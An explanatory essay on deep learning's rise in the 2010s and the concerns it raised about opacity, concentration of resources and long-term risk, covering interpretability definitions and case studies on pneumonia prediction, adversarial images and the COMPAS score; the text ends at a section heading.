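# Opacity, concentrated resources and long-term risk: the concerns raised by deep learning in the 2010s

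## What deep learning changed in the 2010s

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. The programs are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the 1950s, but for long periods had little success. From 2012 on, neural networks that learned from large data sets on graphics chips, originally designed for video games, overtook other methods at recognising images, then at playing games, then at processing language.

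Three concerns grew along with these successes. Opacity means that the people affected by a system, or even its makers, cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Concentration is the worry that only a few rich organisations can afford to build the best systems. Long-term risk is the possibility that much more capable future systems will escape human control and cause lasting catastrophe. All three concerns are older than 2012, but specific features of deep learning made each more pressing.

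### Neural networks and training

A single unit only multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total. In many networks, it passes on zero instead if the total is negative, so a unit with two inputs computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c). The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

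A complete network can be very small. Take a hallway light with two switches, a and b, each 0 when down and 1 when up, where the light should be on if exactly one switch is up. Three units suffice:

- h₁ = max(0, a + b)
- h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

With both switches down, everything is 0 and the light is off. With one up, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. With both up, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0 again. No single unit can do this, whatever its weights. According to Koch and Peterson's history of the field, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof in 1969 that the one-layer networks of the day could not solve a class of simple problems, and interest in the approach collapsed until the 1980s.

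In the hallway example a person chose the numbers, but training can find them. Suppose the last weight starts at −1 instead of −2 and the rest are already right. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the actual and correct outputs, here 1. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight as twice the difference times h₂, or 2. The slope is positive, so raising the weight would increase the error, and the training procedure lowers it by some fraction of the slope. With a fraction of 0.25, the weight goes from −1 to −1.5 and the output from 1 to 0.5. The next two steps take the weight to −1.75 and then −1.875, and further steps bring it closer to −2.

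A real training run adjusts all the parameters together, over many examples. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope for each parameter by working backwards from the error at the output. The procedure never requires a unit to represent anything a person would recognise.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs, which online workers labelled by hand. From 2010, an annual contest used part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

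In 2012 neural networks from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

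The network, later known as AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, which had about 10,000 parameters. AlexNet's success came mostly from its size and from the data and chips that made that size workable. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on the stricter measure, which allows only one guess.

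Over the next year or two, most computer vision researchers switched to deep networks. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three, according to an epilogue that Krizhevsky and colleagues added when the paper was reprinted.

### Games and language

Networks that recognise photographs learn to match inputs to known answers. In 2015 a team at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought the year before, showed that a deep network could also learn to choose actions. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the screen pixels and the score. For each possible move, the network estimated the total future score, with later points counting for less. Training pushed each estimate towards the points just won plus the discounted value of the best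 next move.

The program beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it got more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In *Breakout* it learned to tunnel round the side of the wall so that the ball destroyed the bricks from behind. It did badly at games that require long-term planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers used the same method for every game but trained a new network for each, so no single program could play them all.

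DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go from records of human games and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Many specialists had thought such a win was about a decade away. In 2017 DeepMind published a version that learned without any records of human games.

Advances in language followed, using a different method. Researchers at Google had found by 2013 that a network could learn useful patterns by predicting words in ordinary text, which avoided the cost of labelling. In 2017 another Google group introduced the Transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to every other. In 2018 Google's BERT and the first GPT model from OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, combined the two ideas. Developers trained one large network on raw text and then adapted it to many tasks with a little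 extra training. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the 2012 ImageNet network. It could write passable paragraphs, and it made crude attempts at translation and summary without training specific to those tasks.

### How the method fed each concern

The ImageNet network is opaque because its features came from training, and nobody specified what it should look for. The 96 small filters in its first layer can be printed as pictures, and most of them respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. The network ran across two graphics cards, and in every training run the filters on one card became largely insensitive to colour while those on the other became largely specific to it. Krizhevsky and colleagues discovered this by inspecting the filters after training. Later layers are harder to inspect because they operate on the outputs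 of earlier ones, and most of the parameters are in the sixth layer.

Some researchers objected to this from the start. Around the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The objection was badly wrong as a forecast of which method would win, but it was more accurate about how little people learn from a trained network.

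Resources became concentrated because deep learning results improve with more data and hardware. According to the 2012 paper, its results could get better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". An organisation with enough money could buy more of these graphics chips and gather more data without waiting, and the computing power behind leading systems grew enormously over the decade. Rival methods could not make nearly as much use of chips or data, in Koch and Peterson's account, so the shift to neural networks favoured companies such as Google and Facebook that already had both. A university group achieved the 2012 result on two gaming cards, but resources became concentrated after it was widely known that larger scale improved results.

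The link to long-term risk is less direct. One method, with modest changes, worked on photographs, video games, Go and text earlier than many experts had expected. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most vision researchers had assumed that a network learning only from labelled examples would never classify objects in natural images. If specialists can be that wrong about their own subject, their assurances that far more capable systems are far off carry less weight.

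That inference deserves some caution, because these descriptions of the doubters come from the people who proved them wrong. Experts have also expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The record is better evidence for wide uncertainty about timing than for a belief that progress always comes earlier than expected.

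### Contests and the narrowing of the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks explain much of why nearly the whole field moved to deep learning even though its drawbacks were known. Benchmarks are shared tests in which every entrant works on the same task and data, and the highest score wins. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives going back to the 1950s, and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues.

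By the late 1980s AI had disappointed its funders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to see what it was paying for, so it set up contests in speech recognition. In 1987 a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. A year later the statistical approach won easily, settling a dispute that had been argued over for decades.

For the next twenty years accuracy mattered most, but other qualities still counted. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that needed little data, and some popular methods, such as decision trees, produced models that a person could read. After 2012 neural networks became so much more accurate than other methods that these qualities counted for little. The number of papers on neural networks surged in 2013, while the number on rival approaches stayed flat and so shrank as a share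 of the fast-growing field. For a researcher who needed a record score to publish, the safe choice was to make a small improvement to the current best network.

Opacity may have strengthened the habit of judging models by their benchmark scores. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues that networks nobody could explain were hard to judge except by their scores. On this account, benchmarks favoured deep learning, which in turn made the field depend on them.

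The paper counts show when the field converged, but they don't rule out the simpler explanation that researchers switched because neural networks worked much better on problems people wanted solved. Koch and Peterson accept much of this, and they attribute both the speed and the narrowness of the progress to benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* views much the same events more favorably and calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. The disagreement is mostly about what the field gave up and whether it could have made the same gains another way.

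### Measuring the rise in concern

Newspaper coverage offers one way to check whether worry about AI grew in the 2010s. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) used the *New York Times* as a proxy for public discussion. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles published between 1986 and 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

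The share of AI articles that raised fears of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the thirty years.

The tripling is based on little data, because the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in three decades, fewer than eight a year. One worker's vote was enough to count a paragraph. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were false alarms. Requiring two votes removed the false alarms but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on the newspaper labels and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit, where loss of control followed a similar trend between 2010 and 2015. This is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond one newspaper,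 but it doesn't help to confirm the results for the 1980s.

The timing also makes it hard to credit deep learning with the change. Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, three years before the ImageNet result. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, and mention both the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the field's long-term future.

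Research papers, by contrast, rarely mentioned ethics in their titles. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading AI, robotics and computing venues for words such as "ethics", "privacy", "accountability" and "unemployment", and removed irrelevant matches by hand. At the main AI and robotics conferences, the rate never exceeded about 12 matches per thousand titles in any five-year period. Two of the AI conferences showed signs of growing interest, and the others showed no clear trend. Terms such as "deep learning" rose steeply from the early 2010s, but there was no comparable rise in ethical terms.

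Where abstracts were available, an ethics word in the abstract also appeared in the title only 11.5% of the time, so a search of titles misses many papers that mention ethics. For other keywords the figure was 8.7%, and Prates and colleagues therefore reason that counting abstracts would have made ethics look even more marginal by comparison. The study also left out workshops, where much early discussion of such topics takes place, and could not capture other forms of concern, such as the open letter on AI's risks and benefits that many researchers signed in 2015.

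Neither study measured all three concerns. The newspaper study tracked loss of control but had no category for opacity or concentration of resources. The other study's list of title words included "accountability" but not "interpretability", "transparency" or "safety", so it would usually have missed a paper on how to explain a network's outputs. Together, the studies support the fairly modest claim that fear of losing control became more common in one major newspaper, while ethical vocabulary stayed rare in the titles of papers at the field's main conferences.

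Fast and Horvitz cite two opinion polls, from 2015 and 2016, and read them as agreeing with the newspaper results that optimism about AI outweighed pessimism while fear for human survival and jobs was growing. Such polls were new and nobody had repeated them over the years, so they are better evidence of the level of public fear than of its growth.

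## What it means to call a neural network opaque

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. The label covers both systems whose workings are kept secret and systems whose workings nobody fully understands. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the company cited interpretability as a reason for this choice. Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, nonetheless counts credit scores among his main examples of black boxes. A bad score can cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower never learns exactly how the company calculated it. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of some large neural networks,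 but nobody can fully explain how those networks work.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist, distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A regulator can remedy this by making a company publish its code, or by having an independent auditor examine the code in confidence if publication would expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system.

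Another form of opacity comes from a lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so even a published program is opaque to them. As a remedy, Burrell proposes educating the general public and people, such as journalists, who investigate on the public's behalf.

The remaining form of opacity comes from machine learning itself. Training adjusts many numbers at once to reduce error, and the result need not correspond to the concepts or step-by-step arguments that people use. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. This opacity affects the engineers who built the system as well as outsiders. She suggests more modest remedies here: using simpler models, testing outputs for faults such as discrimination without trying to explain each output, and keeping machine learning out of some critical uses.

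Publishing the code makes it no longer secret but does little about the mismatch. The same code runs before training, when the network's answers are useless, and after training, when they are accurate. Everything specific to the task is in the parameters. If the company publishes those too, the reader gets a long list of numbers, none of which a programmer chose for a reason.

Burrell demonstrated the mismatch on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with one layer of units between the image and the answer. She displayed each unit's weights as a picture. The pictures looked largely like noise, although the network read digits well. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 or a 7 would mention closed loops, bars and diagonal strokes, but the pictures did not show separate units for these features. Burrell had the code and could follow it, so neither secrecy nor lack of skill explains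 the result.

Legible parts do sometimes appear, like the edge filters in the 2012 ImageNet network, but only as a by-product of training for accuracy.

Her other demonstration used a spam filter that gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. A person recognises a typical scam email by its story, in which a stranger offers a fortune in return for help. The filter has no representation of the story and classifies the email by word weights, many of them for words that are harmless on their own. Anyone can check the sum, but a person wouldn't give that kind of reason. The mismatch is therefore a matter of degree and also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks.

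People complained about impenetrable software well before the 2010s. In a 1987 discussion in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, recalled in Eurozine, the moderator remarked that complex operations were often a mystery even to the programmers who wrote them. Such software is hard to follow because there is so much of it, but somebody wrote each line for a purpose and could in principle explain it. Training sets the parameters of a neural network, so there is no programmer who chose each value and could explain its purpose.

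### Pasquale's argument about secrecy

Pasquale, a law professor, defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and is mostly concerned with how companies produce it. They use real secrecy, such as locks and passwords, and legal secrecy, such as a duty of confidentiality enforced by the courts. When secrecy fails, they can obfuscate, for example by answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Because companies do these things on purpose, the law can make them stop.

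His definition excludes unknowns that nobody can remedy. In an endnote, he calls these mysteries, which people cannot solve or dissect. Burrell's mismatch would be a mystery in this sense if it turned out to be permanent.

In 2015, Pasquale had less reason to worry about systems that their own makers cannot explain, because he was writing about search, finance and reputation systems that he describes as complex formulas devised by engineers. He thought secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies. That view is sensible when a company employs the people who wrote the formula. It is less helpful with a trained network, because a disclosure order can only obtain what somebody knows or has on file, and the staff may not know why the network refused a particular loan.

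He did not think disclosure was enough even in finance. Banks had responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complicated, so he wanted regulators to limit complexity as well. He suggested that some transactions too complex to explain to outsiders should perhaps not exist. Burrell's proposal to keep machine learning out of some critical uses is quite similar.

Whether opacity can be remedied also depends on who is looking and when. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that reflects this. A process is essentially opaque to a particular knower at a particular time if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant about the process. By this definition, code that is opaque to a loan applicant may be clear to an engineer, and a network that no one could understand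 in 2016 could become less opaque as methods improve.

### Lipton's definitions

Burrell and Pasquale classify the causes of opacity, while Lipton, a computer scientist, asks what it would mean for a model not to be opaque. He complains that researchers keep calling some models interpretable and others not without defining the word, and he finds that it covers several separate ideas. He mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model.

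Transparency can apply at three levels:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, go through every calculation needed to produce the output.
- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to training. People understand the procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will settle on a single solution even on data nobody has seen yet.

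A post-hoc explanation may be useful without revealing anything about how the model works. It might be a sentence, a picture of the pixels that most affected the output, or a past case, such as an earlier tumour that resembles the one the model has just classified as malignant.

The two-switch network from the hallway example is simulatable, because a person can work out its output by hand in a few seconds. It is also decomposable, because we can say what each hidden unit does. One counts the switches that are up, and the other is active only when both are up.

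Researchers still use these categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by the same three kinds of transparency. But nobody has turned them into a measurement that the field accepts. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) states that interpretability still has no precise technical definition. It proposes a practical test instead, in which part of a model counts as interpretable if people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the information in that part.

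### The definitions applied to hard cases

Lipton's definitions of interpretability only partly support the common claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Under these definitions, whether a model is interpretable depends partly on its size.

| Case | Simulatable | Decomposable | Training procedure understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | No | Yes, if the inputs mean something | Yes |
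| Decision tree 20 questions deep | One prediction, but not the whole tree | Yes | Partly |
| Neural network with 432 parameters | Yes, in about a working day | Partly | No |
| Published network with billions of parameters | No | Mostly not | No |
| Human expert | No | No | No |

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With 10,000 inputs, a person taking ten seconds per multiplication would need about 28 hours without a break, and nobody could keep the whole model in mind. The hallway network is far more transparent in this sense. The linear model's advantage is that each weight seems to represent how strongly one input counts for or against the outcome.

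Even in a linear model, the meaning of a weight can change with the choice of other inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Weights can also mislead when inputs nearly duplicate each other. If x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal, then 3x₁ − 2x₂ gives nearly the same predictions as x₁ alone, so the −2 is not evidence that x₂ lowers the outcome.

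Linear models have a clear advantage in training. If there are enough varied examples to fix all the weights, the error plotted against the weights forms a bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this learning opacity and distinguishes it from prediction opacity, which is about how the finished network produces an output. It traces learning opacity to features that also make complex natural systems hard to understand, such as feedback and sensitivity to starting conditions.

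A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A tree 20 questions deep can have about a million endpoints. A patient could check the 20 answers that led to one diagnosis, but no doctor could read the whole tree and say how it diagnoses patients in general. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* deals with the problem by limiting the depth of its trees.

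Small neural networks show that being able to carry out a calculation is different from understanding it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, ARC worked out from the weights why it succeeds and why it fails about once in 13,000 tries. ARC could more or less do the same for a network with 32 parameters.

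ARC could not do it for a network with 432 parameters. The network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Running it by hand takes about 2,900 multiplications, or eight hours at ten seconds each. ARC could interpret some parts. One unit roughly stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number raised that maximum. But most of the 16 units have many connections and no plain description.

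ARC's standard is stricter than Lipton's. Its researchers want to calculate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by running the network on examples. A partial account of the units could satisfy many people without meeting that standard. Even so, the result makes it hard to blame opacity on size alone. ARC thinks understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions.

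A published network of that size is not secret, and experts can read its code, but opacity from mismatch remains. With seven billion parameters, producing one fragment of a word requires roughly seven billion multiplications, which would take a person more than 2,000 years at the same ten seconds each. Publication still helps, because outside researchers can measure any part of the network and see what happens when they alter it. Mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms by which a model works, depends on this kind of access. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists among the open problems how to divide a network into understandable parts and whether a single correct division exists.

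### Are human experts any less opaque?

Lipton points out that people have none of his three kinds of transparency. A radiologist can say that a shadow has an irregular edge, but cannot describe the brain processes that led to the diagnosis. The radiologist gives a post-hoc explanation, which may come from a different process than the diagnosis did.

Psychologists have evidence that such explanations can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies (summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare), passers-by judged clothing laid out in a row and strongly favoured the item on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked. The interpretation is still disputed. *Telling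 Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what it should be able to detect in this case.

"Choice blindness" experiments provide more direct evidence. Participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

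Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this sort in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* to argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. Hill restates the argument as two premises before opposing it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

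In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) challenges the claim that human and AI decision-making are equally transparent. He argues that people treat a stated reason as a commitment, partly because others criticise them for inconsistency. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience is under pressure to apply the same test to the next. When participants in the face experiments chose again later, they kept choosing the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. A separate program that explains a network's outputs does not influence the network in this way. If it reports that a model predicting reoffending relied on age when the model relied on ethnicity, the model will go on relying on ethnicity.

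This is a good reason to think human explanations can predict later decisions, but they may still be wrong about earlier ones. The participants began to act consistently with a reason that had played no part in their original choice, and a rejected job applicant usually wants to know the reason for a decision already made. Peters claimed only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knew of no study that directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions.

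Even if neural networks and people were equally opaque, it would not follow that the same standard of explanation should apply to both. An engineer who has to correct a technical fault in a network needs to know how it works, while a hospital can supervise a radiologist without knowing how the radiologist's brain works. Investigators can also record every intermediate value in a network, change one and run the same case again, which they cannot do with a person. It is therefore reasonable to expect a fuller explanation of a network's decisions, although so far the measurements are much easier to take than to interpret.

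## Whether opacity matters when a system works

A fuller explanation takes effort and sometimes costs accuracy, so it needs a justification. If a network is right more often than any alternative, it is fair to ask what anyone loses by not knowing how it works. The usual argument that opacity does harm has three premises:

1. A test score does not measure everything people want from a system.
2. Some faults that matter in use therefore survive testing.
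3. Only an understanding of how the system works will reveal those faults.

Good evidence supports the first two claims. The third is too strong, because researchers have found serious faults in networks they did not understand. A weaker version, that understanding a network reveals some faults that ordinary testing misses, is well supported.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor.

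The project also tried a program that was less accurate but learned readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without admission. If they had relied on a model that rated asthmatics as low risk, they would have sent home people who needed intensive care.

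A standard test could not have revealed this. It measures accuracy on records held back from training, and the asthmatics in those records had received the same intensive care, so using the asthma pattern would have improved a model's score.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma entry, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns remained. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

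Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, using a generalised additive model. This kind of model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. With p as the probability of death, the version they used is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs that matter jointly. A doctor can look at each curve and see how much, say, a temperature of 41°C adds to the risk. The model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

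The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed other patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients, whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

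This is strong evidence that a model can score well and still have a dangerous fault, but it is weaker evidence against using neural networks. Nobody deployed the networks, and the claim that they had learned the asthma pattern is an inference. The researchers could have tested it by changing the asthma entry in real records and watching the output, but they first needed a reason to suspect asthma, which they found in the readable rules. A hospital could therefore use the opaque model and train a readable one on the same data to look for harmful patterns. This check would miss any pattern that only the more accurate, opaque model had learned, which was the researchers' original worry.

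Deep networks make the same sort of mistake. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that read chest X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a network can lose accuracy when a hospital buys new equipment.

### Adversarial examples

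The pneumonia fault came from the data, but researchers found another kind of fault by searching for inputs that would fool a network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. The 2012 ImageNet network labelled a varied set of photographs "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

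Random changes to an image are much less harmful than changes designed to fool a particular network. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, the network still labelled about half correctly. The designed changes were about one-sixteenth as strong and reduced its accuracy to zero. Ordinary test images almost never contain the combination of small changes that causes these errors, so a network can score very well and still have this weakness.

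Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much quicker way to calculate the change:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error. The gradient ∇ₓ J is the slope of the error with respect to each pixel, which backpropagation can calculate as it does for the weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. Each pixel's value then changes by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error.

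Tiny changes to an image can make a network mislabel it because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel moves by 0.007 in the worst direction, the total shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, to change a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with larger changes that left the digits readable, one network got 89.4% wrong and was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. Training on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

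Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a "Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered images slightly so that a network would misclassify them, for instance a dog as a cat, relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on only these images. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on unaltered photographs. The faint patterns added by the alterations must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, and networks use them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

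People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. They scored well above chance on most of the images.

Adversarial examples are strong evidence that faults can survive testing. They also count against the premise that only understanding a system reveals its faults, because researchers found them by running a search and tried to explain them only afterwards. Readable models are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on adversarial images.

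Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. An attacker can then slightly change many unrelated features at once, and the overlaps add up to a large error in the feature that matters. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 units, more overlap made the network easier to fool, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of overlap.

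*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this idea to the 2019 experiment. Training against attacks makes a network drop the faint, fragile patterns, so it has fewer features to fit in. The study used artificial data in which the researchers chose in advance which patterns would be fragile, and the network dropped exactly those.

### The COMPAS score

Critics of opaque AI often cite COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48%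 of white defendants had received a low score.

*Northpointe's Response to ProPublica*, from the company that made the score, rejected the charge of racial bias on the grounds that a high score was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

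Both sides' figures can be right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the quantities are tied together by

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders wrongly labelled low-risk. In the Broward data p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. The formula then gives an FPR of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Publishing the score's workings would not remove this conflict, and neither would replacing it with a simple formula. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

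Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, using surveys and research on crime, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if Northpointe published it. Its opacity is the kind Burrell attributes to deliberate secrecy. ProPublica reported that the company described the basics of the formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

The secrecy did make the dispute harder to resolve. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the score. According to the company's documentation, the score falls in a straight line with age. Among people with no known criminal history, however, it seemed to fall by 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. ProPublica had also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age, criminal record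 and other factors. Rudin and colleagues dispute this finding because, they argue, the adjustment wrongly assumed a straight line. That criticism is not quite accurate, since ProPublica's published regression used three broad age bands. But with bands that broad, an effect of age could still be mistaken for one of race, and nobody outside the company can check whether it was.

Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin calculates that if clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires, which have 130 or more items, will contain an error. But the company, by then renamed equivant, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items do not affect the risk score. If only 20 did, about 18% of scores would contain an error. The case is a good argument for publishing scores that courts rely on, but it is not evidence about deep learning.

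### Rudin's case for simple models

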